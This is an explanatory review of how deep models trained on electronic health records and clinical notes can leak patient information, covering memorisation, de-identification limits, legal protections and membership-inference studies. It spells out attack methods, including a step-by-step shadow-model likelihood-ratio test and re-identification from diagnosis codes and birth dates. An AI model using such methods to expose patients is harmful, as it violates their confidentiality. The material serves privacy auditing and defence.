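# Privacy leakage from deep models trained on electronic health records and clinical text

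## What do models learn from patient records, and what counts as a leak?

Hospitals and clinics keep an electronic health record (EHR) for each patient, containing diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, and the notes that doctors and nurses write. Over the past decade, researchers and companies have trained deep neural networks on these records to predict who will fall seriously ill, assign billing codes or summarise long charts. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the program's predictions fit the examples. Most of what the network learns applies to many patients, for instance that people with diabetes often take metformin, but some of it can concern one person. Privacy leakage happens when someone who has access to the trained model, but no right to see the records, uses the model to find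 out something about a patient whose record was used to train it.

### Codes and notes

Take an invented patient, a woman of 61 who arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. The hospital's database stores her visit as dated codes, and this is her structured record:

| Time | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:10 | (arrival) | Emergency department |
| 3 March, 09:50 | LOINC 2345-7 | Blood glucose, 212 mg/dL |
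| 3 March, 12:05 | ATC J01DD04 | Ceftriaxone, an antibiotic |
| 6 March, 10:00 | ICD-10 J18.9 | Pneumonia |
| 6 March, 10:00 | ICD-10 E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes |
| 6 March, 10:00 | ICD-10 F10.20 | Alcohol dependence |

The doctor who saw her also wrote a clinical note:

> 61-year-old school bus driver, type 2 diabetes, four days of productive cough and fever. Lives with her sister. Has drunk about a bottle of wine a night since her divorce and is worried her employer will find out. Chest film shows right lower lobe pneumonia. Start ceftriaxone, recheck glucose, offer alcohol counselling.

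No code covers the bus, the divorce or the worry about her employer. Clinicians often paste text from a patient's earlier notes into new ones, a habit called copy-forward. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* that the same private sentence may therefore appear many times in a model's training data.

Before training, software splits notes and codes into tokens, the units that a model processes. Notes become words and pieces of words. For codes, the developer has to choose what each token contains, as Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*. The glucose test and its result can be one token ("glucose, top tenth of results") or two, and time can be represented by the patient's age in days or by separate tokens for the gaps between events. In *Constructing and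 Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) replace each measurement with the tenth of the range it falls in, add tokens for time gaps and drop the original timestamps. The woman's visit would then become roughly: arrival, 40 minutes, glucose, ninth tenth, two hours, ceftriaxone, three days, pneumonia, type 2 diabetes, alcohol dependence. This removes the date and the exact glucose value but keeps the order of events, which over a long history can be unique to one patient. In the data that Stibbe and colleagues used, half of the training patients had more than 337 tokens and one had 221,352.

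### Models and their training

An encoder takes in a whole record and returns an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that represents the record. Developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings to predict an outcome such as readmission. An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. By repeating this step, it can continue a patient's history from its opening, code by code or word by word. Chatbots generate text the same way. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) lists BEHRT and CEHR-BERT among the encoders for structured records, and ETHOS and EHRMamba among the models that generate them.

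The difference between autoregressive models and encoders matters for privacy because an autoregressive model generates text and can therefore reproduce passages from its training data. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that when developers adapt an encoder to a labelling task, they replace the part that filled in missing words with one that outputs only labels, so nobody can prompt it to recite a passage. The two types do overlap in use. For example, Guo and colleagues trained next-token models and then used embeddings from them for 74 prediction tasks.

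Pretraining, the first stage of training, starts from random weights and needs no labels. The model predicts the next token in the data, or one the developer has hidden, and training corrects it using the actual token. An EHR foundation model is a large model pretrained this way on many patients' structured records and then used for many tasks. Models of clinical notes seldom start from random weights. Their developers usually take a general language model and keep training it to predict the next token in medical text, which is called continued pretraining. Ronaghi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model, making three passes over 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices.

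Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of one task with the answers attached, such as inpatient records paired with the correct diagnosis. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, fine-tuned models this way on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They found that up to 87% of what models had memorised during continued pretraining remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks. A hospital that adapts a medical model trained elsewhere may therefore acquire memorised information about another institution's patients.

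### The MIMIC data

To test whether a model leaks, a researcher has to know exactly whose records it was trained on, and few hospitals will let outsiders see that. Most published work therefore uses MIMIC, a family of de-identified datasets from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) contains codes and notes for more than 40,000 intensive-care patients between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), adds emergency patients and runs to 2022. It covers about 364,600 people, of whom 141,175 came only to the emergency department. The free text is in a companion dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which has 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports.

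MIMIC's maintainers shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, keeping the intervals within that patient's history, and in the MIMIC-IV notes they replaced each name or other identifier they found with three underscores. This limits what the experiments can show, because a model trained on MIMIC may reproduce a patient's diagnoses or a doctor's phrasing but will hardly ever reproduce a real name. Partly for this reason, Ronaghi and colleagues used identifiable notes, and their results are more relevant to a hospital that trains on its own raw files.

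Anyone who wants access to MIMIC must take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement that forbids attempts to identify patients. Since April 2024, the maintainers have also asked users to treat any model derived from the data as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement.

### What an attacker holds and what an attacker learns

In **membership inference**, the attacker already has all or much of a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attack usually relies on models fitting their training examples a little better than new ones. Membership alone can be sensitive, depending on what the training set was. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data amounts to having the disease. Membership can also reveal where a person was treated.

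In **attribute inference**, an attacker uses known facts about a person to infer an unknown one. For example, an employer who knows a bus driver's age, sex and prescriptions might use a model to guess how much she drinks.

**Extraction** means getting the model to output text or codes from its training data. The attacker supplies an opening, which may be the first lines of a note or only a name and an appointment date, and learns whatever the model writes next, provided there is some way to tell recall from invention. (NIST also describes "model extraction", which is the theft of the model itself and a separate matter.)

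In **reconstruction**, an attacker tries to rebuild a model's input from something the model computed, such as an embedding from a hospital's search system or the weight changes that one hospital sends to another when they train a model jointly. The attacker can do this without knowing anything about the patient beforehand. NIST uses the word more widely, for any recovery of an individual's data from released statistics or a trained model.

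An attack is more worrying when the attacker needs to know less about the patient beforehand. Ronaghi and colleagues arrange this knowledge in levels. The lowest includes only what an acquaintance could know: age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. The next levels are the patient's name, a partial list of medicines such as a pharmacist or carer would have, the contents of an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, clinician and practice), and finally the opening of the patient's latest note. For coded records, the levels used by Tonekaboni and colleagues range from no information, through age or sex, to the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the patient's history. An attacker who has 50 codes from a patient's chart has already seen much of it, so an attack that needs that many adds less to what they know than one that works from an appointment reminder.

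Leakage also depends on the attacker's access to the model. With what security researchers call black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to them. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights on a private machine and can inspect every number it computes, for as long as it takes. Publishing a model's weights gives everybody white-box access. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that black-box attacks nearly always did worse than ordinary statistical guesswork from similar data, while white-box attacks could be surprisingly effective even when the attacker had little data.

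A system in use can also leak private information by repeating in its output what a user has just entered. This kind of leak requires neither an attacker nor any recall of training data. In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (Chim, Pearson and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote visit notes from consultation transcripts and included private details about patients' relatives, friends and colleagues.

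### Scoring an attack

Two measures recur in the experiments. One is the AUROC, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order when each person who has a condition is paired with each person who doesn't. For example, an attacker might use a model to score five people for HIV. The two who have the virus get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The infected person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

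The AUROC describes the whole ranking, but an attacker usually cares about particular people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is more informative for that purpose. It is the share of people the attacker labels positive who really are positive. If the attacker labels everyone with a score above 0.5 as having HIV, that is two people, one of whom has it, so the PPV is 50%. With a cut-off of 0.8, the attacker labels only one person, correctly, so the PPV is 100%, but the attacker misses the other infected person.

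PPV also depends on how common the condition is. Among 100 people with HIV and 100 without it, an attack that flags 90% of the infected and 10% of the uninfected makes 90 correct flags and 10 false ones, a PPV of 90%. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% are infected, the same attack makes 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, a PPV of about 8%. The AUROC would be the same in both groups. Researchers often build test groups in which about half the patients have the condition, because that makes comparisons easier. In the test group of Ronaghi and colleagues, 45.5% of patients had HIV, against 0.99% in their training data. Unless false alarms are very rare, a PPV from such a group is a poor guide to how accurate the attack would be on all of a clinic's patients.

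### Memorisation and generalisation

A model can correctly guess a patient's diagnosis without leaking it. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. A good model should suggest tuberculosis (TB), as a doctor would. This is generalisation, because the prediction uses a pattern that many patients share and works just as well for patients who were not in the training data. If the 36-year-old has only high blood pressure and knee pain, nothing in that description suggests TB. A model that predicts TB anyway, because this patient had it in the training data, has memorised the patient's record and leaked the diagnosis.

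The output is the same word in both cases. What separates them is what the model would have done without that record, and there is a definition that captures this exactly. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2023 under the name counterfactual memorisation, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it:

mem(x) = E[ L(A(S), x) ] − E[ L(A(S′), x) ]

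Here x is one training record, S is a random portion of the training data that includes x, and S′ is a random portion that leaves x out. A(S) is the model trained on S, L measures how accurate that model is on x, and E is the average over many such portions and training runs. As an invented example, if models trained on the knee-pain patient's record give TB a probability of 0.62, and models trained without it give 0.01, the memorisation score is 0.61. For the coughing patient, the probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.38, which gives a score of only 0.02 even though the record contains good grounds for predicting TB.

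Repeatedly retraining a large model to check individual records takes too much computation, so auditors usually compare training patients with held-out patients from the same hospitals, whose records they kept out of training. They run the same attack on both groups. Success on held-out patients shows how often medical inference alone works, and only the extra success on training patients is evidence of memorisation. The groups must be similar, or the gap could have another cause, such as longer charts in one group. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, Ronaghi and colleagues selected four groups of 100 patients, divided by whether they were in the training data and whether they had the diagnosis, and matched them on age, sex and number of notes.

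An experiment by Stibbe and colleagues shows why the comparison is needed. They took 300 training patients diagnosed with depression, prompted their model with just enough of the start of each history to single that patient out, and generated 20 continuations per patient. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations, compared with 16.8% for held-out patients with depression and 11.0% for training patients without the diagnosis. The model was mostly producing depression at roughly the rate at which it occurs, but the 16.4% figure alone would have looked like a leak of psychiatric diagnoses.

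Averages of this kind can still hide a few badly exposed people. If the model had recalled the diagnosis every time for three of the 300, the overall rate would have moved by less than one percentage point. Small gaps are also hard to interpret because everything in a record is medically related. Stibbe and colleagues therefore also used canaries, which are random markers placed in the training data. They added a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history, so medical knowledge could not help predict it. To check the method, they trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it had plainly memorised them. It recovered the labels with an AUROC of 1.00 for those patients and 0.50 for held-out patients. Canaries show that a model can retain something about a single patient, but not that it will reveal a diagnosis.

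Not everything a model memorises is harmful. Li and colleagues distinguish beneficial memorisation, such as accurate recall of a clinical guideline, from uninformative and harmful memorisation. When they checked passages that one model had reproduced word for word, 192 were the same stock disclaimers from a medical website. Clinical notes are full of similar boilerplate ("negative for chest pain, shortness of breath"), and a model that repeats it reveals nothing about anyone. For text, then, a leak must reveal medical information that is specific to the patient and that the model could only have got from the training data.

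People disagree about whether it counts as a leak when a model exposes someone without having memorised anything. Suppose an insurer can use a model to guess alcohol dependence from a list of prescriptions, and the guesses are equally good for patients in the training data and for strangers. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* likewise found that its white-box attacks had a similar positive predictive value on training and non-training records, so they were drawing on what the model had learned about the population. Some researchers hold that such inference is simply science and no threat to privacy, but the paper treats an attack that beats ordinary statistical guesswork as a legitimate reason for alarm about releasing the model. Leaving a patient's record out of training would not protect her from the insurer, because the guess would be just as good without it. Differential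 privacy would not protect her either, since it limits how much one person's data can change a model.

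## Why are health records more sensitive than other training data?

Health records are riskier training data than most text because disclosure can seriously harm a patient, and because a medical history is often distinctive enough to identify the patient even without a name.

### What disclosure has led to

Prosecution is the easiest harm to count because it leaves court files. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025), a report by Pregnancy Justice, a nonprofit that supports abortion rights, found that over the next two years prosecutors in 16 states brought at least 412 cases against people for crimes connected with their own pregnancy, pregnancy loss or birth. Substance use was alleged in 399 cases and was the only allegation in 268. In 22 cases the substance was a medication-assisted treatment, the kind of drug doctors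 prescribe for opioid addiction. In 264 cases, information that supported the prosecution came from a medical setting. These are allegations, not proven facts, and almost three-quarters of the cases came from Alabama and Oklahoma, so the risk depends heavily on where a patient lives. Over the first three years, the group counted more than 900 women charged, as reported in Kansas Press Association's *900+ women nationwide criminally charged for their conduct during pregnancies* (2026).

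Abortion itself has led to far fewer charges. The three-year count includes 13 allegations that a woman had obtained, sought or researched an abortion. In the first year after the ruling, only one charge alleged a breach of an abortion ban, under a law no longer in force, according to ABC News' *More women are charged with pregnancy-related crimes since Roe's end, study finds*. Fear of prosecution can do harm even without a charge. The family of Candi Miller, a Georgia woman who died after taking abortion pills, said she had avoided medical treatment because she feared being accused of a crime.

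Dismissals, refused insurance and violence at home seldom produce a public record, so the evidence for them is less systematic. Ronaghi and colleagues list all three among the harms of disclosure, citing sources that include the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on HIV and job discrimination, a *Lancet* commission on stigma in mental health, and a qualitative study of partner violence and children's electronic records. For example, a violent parent with online access to a child's chart may learn that the other parent has asked the paediatrician for help. Insurers can also expose a patient by accident when they send a statement of treatment to the policyholder, who may be a parent or spouse. Guidance and qualitative research can show that such harms happen and how, but not how often.

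All these disclosures came through people and paperwork. They show what can happen when a diagnosis reaches the wrong person, but not how often a trained model could be the source.

### Lasting facts, and facts about relatives

A patient can't change a leaked diagnosis the way they could change a leaked password or replace a stolen bank card. HIV is lifelong, and a past abortion or psychiatric stay remains part of a person's history. Developers also can't recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them, and the information those copies leak can become more harmful over time. For example, lawmakers in about a dozen American states have introduced bills in the past two years to punish women who have abortions, according to the Kansas Press Association, so a clinical note that poses no legal risk to a patient today could do so later.

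Health records also describe people other than the patient. Clinicians routinely ask about family history, and "mother had Huntington's disease" reveals the mother's diagnosis. It also reveals a risk to the patient's brothers and sisters, because each child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the disease. None of these relatives agreed to be in the record, and some may not know what it contains.

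Privacy tests can easily miss disclosures about a patient's relatives. When Ronaghi and colleagues checked whether their model disclosed sensitive diagnoses, they labelled mentions in a family history as ambiguous and left them out of the AUROC and PPV. That was sensible because they were measuring what the model disclosed about the patient, but correctly recalling a sister's bipolar disorder would not have counted in either metric.

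### Special categories and the American rule on addiction treatment

European law treats health data as a "special category" of personal data, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership and sexual orientation. Under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent, medical care by staff who are bound to secrecy, public health, and scientific research under safeguards laid down in law. The organisation also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds that apply to all personal data. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) summarise these grounds in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, and note that the regulation still covers data in which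 names have been replaced with codes, and stops applying only when the data is truly anonymous.

Article 9 of the GDPR treats a sprained ankle and HIV alike. American federal law has no equivalent general category, but it singles out one kind of record for stricter treatment. The regulation 42 CFR Part 2 covers records about patients in substance-use disorder programmes that the federal government runs, regulates or assists. HHS, the US health department, says these records need protection because discrimination and the fear of prosecution deter people from seeking treatment.

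HHS revised the rule, 42 CFR Part 2, in February 2024, and organisations had to comply by 16 February 2026. A patient can now give a single consent for all future uses in treatment, payment and health-care operations. Hospitals and insurers that receive records under that consent may pass them on under HIPAA, the general health privacy law. The rule's central protection is unchanged and stricter than HIPAA's. Nobody may use the records to investigate or prosecute the patient without the patient's written consent or a court order. Counselling notes that a clinician keeps apart from the main record need a separate consent. Violations now carry the same civil and criminal penalties as HIPAA violations, and HHS's Office for Civil Rights announced civil enforcement from the compliance date, as Zick reports in *42 CFR Part 2 civil enforcement is here*.

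Regulators are still working out how to apply the rule. Some people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those on low incomes, can claim exemption from its "community engagement" requirements because of a substance-use disorder. In September 2026 HHS clarified that Part 2 requires the patient's consent for decisions on these exemptions, and that an existing general consent is enough. Stollings (2026), in *Strengthening Critical Protection for Sensitive Substance Use Disorder Information*, welcomed this on behalf of an association of health plans that had lobbied for it.

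Part 2 protects a fact according to where it was recorded. The invented bus driver in the previous section told an emergency doctor that she drank a bottle of wine a night. The doctor's note would probably not be covered, because an ordinary emergency department is not usually a treatment programme as the rule defines it, although the same sentence written at an addiction clinic would be. The revised rule does not require organisations to keep Part 2 records separate, so a hospital that trains a model on its charts may have them mixed with other records and no simple way to tell them apart.

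### How codes single a person out

Information can harm a particular patient only if it can be linked to that person, and removing the name does not reliably prevent this. *The disclosure of diagnosis codes can breach research participants' privacy* (Loukides, Denny and Malin, 2010) examined the de-identified records of 2,800 patients in a Vanderbilt University genetic study. It found that more than 96% had a combination of diagnosis codes that nobody else shared in a population of 1.2 million patients. Thousands of patients share a diabetes code, but far fewer also have gout, a broken wrist and a thyroid disorder.

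The usual remedies barely helped. Replacing specific codes with broader ones reduced the share of identifiable patients by less than 2%, and preventing re-identification altogether would have required deleting over 99% of the three-digit codes in use. The patient histories used to train EHR foundation models are usually even more distinctive because they also keep the order of events.

To carry out the attack, someone must already have the patient's diagnosis codes, know that the patient is in the study, and have access to the database. They can then learn the genetic profile stored with the codes. Malin said of the result that "it was more an illustration that it's possible," as quoted in *Algorithm boosts protection of study subjects’ anonymity*, from Vanderbilt's medical centre (VUMC).

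Finding someone in de-identified health records can take little inside knowledge. In August 2016 the Australian federal health department published 30 years of de-identified billing records for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, after shifting every date by up to two weeks and removing some rare events. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) tested how far ordinary public facts could narrow a search of these records. Teague first looked for herself. The data contained 17,310 women with her year of birth, of whom 59 had also given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. Nobody matched once she added her children's exact birthdays, so she was not in the sample, but she would have been easy to find if she had been.

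Across the whole dataset, more than 55,000 women were unique by their year of birth and the dates on which they had given birth. When the dates were blurred further, about 30,000 women were still unique with shifts of up to 28 days, and more than 9,000 with shifts of up to 90 days, which would already spoil many studies of pregnancy. The researchers then made 43 searches using news stories and online biographies of politicians, footballers and other public figures, and seven of them returned a single matching record. Some of those matches could be coincidences, because the dataset holds only one Australian in ten and the real person might not be in it. For some patients, a second dataset on how often doctors billed for each service across the whole country made the match much more certain.

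Unusual patients are the easiest to identify. In the Australian data, the mother's and baby's years of birth were enough to single out every woman who gave birth late in life, and shifting the dates by a few more weeks would not have prevented this. Malin's team at Vanderbilt likewise found that patients with complex and varied problems stand out more, according to VUMC's *Research shows patient privacy big data can coexist* (2016). Statistical agencies address this by setting minimum counts. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, withholds any figure based on fewer than 11 patients. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI agents that consult one another, uses the same cut-off to decide when a patient is at risk of re-identification.

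Rare diseases raise a further problem. What a model learns about pneumonia from thousands of patients is not specific to any of them. But if only one patient in the training data has a certain metabolic disorder, anything the model learns from the data about how that disorder develops is information about that patient, and generalisation becomes almost indistinguishable from memorisation. Small demographic groups may face a higher risk for the same reason. Rarity can also protect patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that their model, when generating records without a prompt, produced uncommon codes less often than they occurred in the real data. An attacker with no prior knowledge is therefore unlikely to find the rare patient, but one who already knows about the rare disease can include it in the prompt.

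### Pasted text and templates

Copy-forward increases the risk of leakage from clinical notes, because each time a passage comes up in training, the model's weights move a little further towards reproducing it. Suppose a doctor writes one sentence about a patient's drinking and colleagues paste it into 13 later notes. A model that makes three passes over the data will process that sentence 42 times, compared with three times for a sentence that appears in one note. The number of notes is realistic, since patients in the family-practice data that Ronaghi and colleagues used had 14 each on average. Research they cite on general language models has found that models are more likely to memorise and output repeated sequences, including near-copies. Deleting exact duplicates would therefore not be enough, since clinicians often edit what they paste. Ronaghi and colleagues' own results suggest that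 copy-forward increases the recall of sensitive details.

The facts that clinicians copy from note to note often matter for years, such as a past suicide attempt or an HIV diagnosis. They are less likely to keep copying a mention of a sore throat. The information that patients most want to keep private may therefore be repeated most often.

Templates also repeat text, but across patients, because a clinic's software may insert the same list of normal findings into thousands of notes. Ronaghi and colleagues wrote rules to recognise this boilerplate before counting leaks. The rules cover section headings, standard lines beginning "negative for", cross-references such as "see history", and stamps recording who last reviewed an entry and when.

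Harmless boilerplate in clinical notes is hard to separate from sensitive text. A stamp with a doctor's name and a date contains details that help someone prompt a model about a particular appointment. Even "negative for" followed by a list of symptoms is a true statement about one person on one day. It is reasonable to treat such text as harmless for most purposes because its content is mundane, but a template from an HIV clinic would be sensitive.

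### Contextual integrity

None of this explains why the same fact can be harmless in one place and damaging in another. The bus driver wanted her doctor to know about her drinking but dreaded her employer finding out, so she can't have cared only about secrecy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed such cases in a 2004 law-review article with a theory she called contextual integrity. It holds that every social setting has norms about what information is appropriate to reveal there and how it may be passed on. A privacy breach is a flow of information that violates the norms of the setting it came from. Later versions of the theory describe a flow by five features: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

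When the bus driver's doctor refers her to an alcohol counsellor, the recipient is new, but she would expect the referral because its purpose is still her care. If someone at the hospital tells her employer, the same information goes to the wrong recipient on the wrong terms. Her employer may still learn about her drinking through testing, because US rules require employers to test school bus drivers for alcohol and drugs on certain occasions to protect children. The norm allows this testing, with its own procedures and limits, but does not allow the employer to read her chart.

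One weakness of the theory is that established norms can be bad. The child-welfare system was involved in 217 of the 412 prosecutions that Pregnancy Justice counted, and where hospital staff routinely report a pregnant patient's drug use, one could argue that this flow of information follows local norms. Nissenbaum answers that existing norms deserve the benefit of the doubt but can be challenged, for instance if they cause harm or undermine the purpose of the setting. Reporting fails that test if it drives pregnant women away from doctors. Prosecutors would reply that they are protecting the child, and the theory does not settle that dispute.

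A trained model makes contextual integrity harder to maintain because it retains information without the terms on which the patient shared it. It responds to an insurer's prompt just as it would to the same prompt from an emergency doctor. In one test by Tonekaboni and colleagues, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of the histories it generated. They regarded this as sound medical reasoning rather than memorisation, since low counts are common in people with HIV. A clinician would want that suggestion, but an employer who obtained the test result and entered the same prompt would be breaching the patient's privacy, whether or not the patient's record was in the training data.

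### Private facts on the web

Web pages hold private facts too. People write about their depression or HIV on forums, and researchers have extracted personal details from general language models trained on web text. Other kinds of data also contain histories unique to one person. Culnane and colleagues note that researchers re-identified users in a de-identified set of Netflix film ratings by matching them with ratings that people had posted under their names on another site, and that card purchases and phone locations single people out in much the same way. Repeated text is common on the web as well.

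Health records differ from web data in all these respects only in degree, but the difference can be large. The patients studied by Ronaghi and colleagues had a median of 3.8 years of notes and contributed an average of about 37,000 tokens each, all about that one person's body, mind and circumstances. Few people have that much written about them online, and almost nobody has it written by professionals whose job is to be accurate.

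Health records differ in kind from public web text because of how the information was obtained and who could already see it. Someone can decide not to post about an addiction, but can't get proper treatment for it without telling a clinician, who has a duty of confidentiality. A model trained on public pages makes facts easier to find, but a search might have turned them up anyway. A model trained on clinical notes may be the only way for an outsider to learn what the notes contain. Borderline cases, such as stolen medical files posted online, belong with the clinical notes because the patients did not make that information public. The GDPR draws a similar line. Health data on a website is still special-category data, but one of the exceptions in Article 9 applies to data that the person has manifestly made public.

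Confidentiality also matters to people who are not in the training data. If patients believe that a model may reveal what they tell a doctor, some will say less or avoid care. HHS gives this danger as the reason for protecting addiction records.

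## Can someone find out that a patient's record was used in training?

An attacker can tell with near certainty that some patients' records were used in training, but for many other patients the same attack does no better than guessing. Either way, the attacker must already hold some of the patient's data, and what they learn from the attack depends on who else was in the training set.

### What membership reveals

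In an article by Ntumba for Imperial College London, Ben Glocker, a computer scientist at the college, gives the example of a hospital's model that predicts from routine blood tests which cancer patients will benefit from immunotherapy, a treatment that helps the immune system attack a tumour. Everyone in the training set has cancer, so an outsider who had a person's blood test and showed that the model trained on it would learn that the person has cancer, which the test alone doesn't normally reveal. Glocker contrasts this with a model trained on a broad population, where membership "may reveal little". MIMIC-IV is also broad, because its patients came to the hospital for anything from a heart attack to a sprained ankle.

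For many training sets, learning that a patient's record was included suggests a diagnosis without confirming it. A model that detects cancer has to train on people with and without the disease. If half the people in the set have cancer, someone known only to be in the set has a 50% chance of having it, which is far more than an insurer would assume about an applicant who seems healthy. "The more specific the training cohort is, the larger the privacy risk," says Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), who led the largest study of the problem in medicine, in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

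In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle also describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who made her data available for research. Years later, with no sign of the cancer, she applies for supplementary insurance. An attacker has found out that a tumour model was trained on her data, and the information reaches the insurer through a risk profile. She pays a higher premium and never learns why.

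### The likelihood-ratio test

The simplest membership attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it falls below a single cut-off used for all records. This can give wrong answers because some records are easier to predict than others. A model may confidently predict the course of a simple wrist fracture without having trained on that patient's record, and may predict an unusual illness badly even after training on the patient's record.

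Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran the simple attack on a model that classifies small photographs, using equal numbers of training and new images. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it was most confident of membership.

Their own attack compares each record with itself. The attacker works out how a model would behave on this record after training with it and after training without it, and then checks which of the two the target model resembles:

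1. Collect data similar to the target's training data and train many comparison models, which researchers call shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256.
2. Query each comparison model for the probability p that it gives to the correct answer for this record, and convert it to a score, log(p/(1−p)). The conversion stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, so that the scores form a rough bell curve.
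3. Calculate the average and the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores in each half.
4. Query the target model about the record and calculate its score.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve. The result is the likelihood ratio.

Take the blood test of one invented patient. Comparison models that trained without it score it around 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Models that trained with it score it around 2.5, or 92%. The standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, and the target model's score is 2.3. Then:

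ratio = exp(−(2.3 − 2.5)² / (2 × 0.5²)) / exp(−(2.3 − 1.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) = 0.923 / 0.034 ≈ 27

A score of 2.3 is about 27 times as likely if the target trained on this blood test as if it did not. The probability that the patient was in the training set also depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. If one candidate in 100 was in the set, the attack raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 27 to 99, a probability of about 21%. So even with a score near the middle of the "with" curve, the patient probably was not in the set. If the attacker had started with even odds, the probability would be 96%.

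A 21% probability that a patient's record was used in training can still harm her, because an insurer can raise a premium without proof. Suppose that everyone in the training set has cancer and that 2% of the other candidates do. The attack then raises the estimated probability that she has cancer from about 3% to about 23%.

The attacker can reduce the computation by training only the models without the record and calculating how often such a model would score as high as the target does. Here the target's score of 2.3 is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which would happen about 0.5% of the time. The attacker can train these models once and reuse them for every new candidate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this version of the test found at most a fifth fewer members than the full one with the same number of comparison models.

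### Tests on hospital data and clinical text

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced shadow models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. One of their datasets held discharge records from Texas hospitals between 2006 and 2009, with diagnoses, causes of injury (including suicide and drug misuse), age, race and length of stay. They gave 10,000 of these records to Google's model-training service to train a model that predicts which of the 100 most common procedures was a patient's main one. The service revealed nothing about the model's design, and the researchers could only send it queries.

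Shokri and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on new ones. In a test group where half the records were members, the classifier's positive predictive value (the share of records it labelled as members that really were) was above 70% for half of the procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them. The target was a poor model, though. It predicted the right procedure for 66% of its training patients but only 51% of new ones, a clear sign that it had fitted details of the training records. Carlini and colleagues later moved their own results on the Texas hospital data to an appendix because they thought the dataset too simple to support general lessons.

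In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) further trained three general language models on clinical notes from MIMIC-III and other American hospitals. They used the average training error as a single cut-off for flagging passages as training data, and measured leakage as the share of training passages flagged minus the share of new passages flagged. On MIMIC-III the highest leakage was about 7%, for GPT-2, an autoregressive model, when the attacker could inspect the model's internal calculations. With equal numbers of training and new passages, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 53.5%. The encoders leaked less, and the smallest of them leaked least. Averaging the error over all of a patient's passages made the attack stronger, and patients with rarer diseases seemed more exposed.

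Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* that these modest results came partly from the weakness of the attack. They attacked ClinicalBERT, an encoder trained on MIMIC-III notes to fill in missing words. For each passage, they hid 15% of the tokens at a time, recorded how well ClinicalBERT filled the gaps, and compared this with the results of a second model trained on abstracts of medical research papers. If only ClinicalBERT filled the gaps well, the passage was probably in its training data. The comparison raised the AUROC from 0.66, using ClinicalBERT's error alone, to 0.90.

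The AUROC of 0.90 is valid, but it applies to single passages of 20 to 60 tokens, or a sentence or two. The passages that were not in the training data also came from MIMIC-III, so the attack was not just recognising the hospital's style. For passages of 10 to 20 tokens, the AUROC was 0.83. Pooling all of a patient's notes raised it to 0.992. For single passages, it rose to 0.96 when the model was trained on notes with the patient's name added to each passage.

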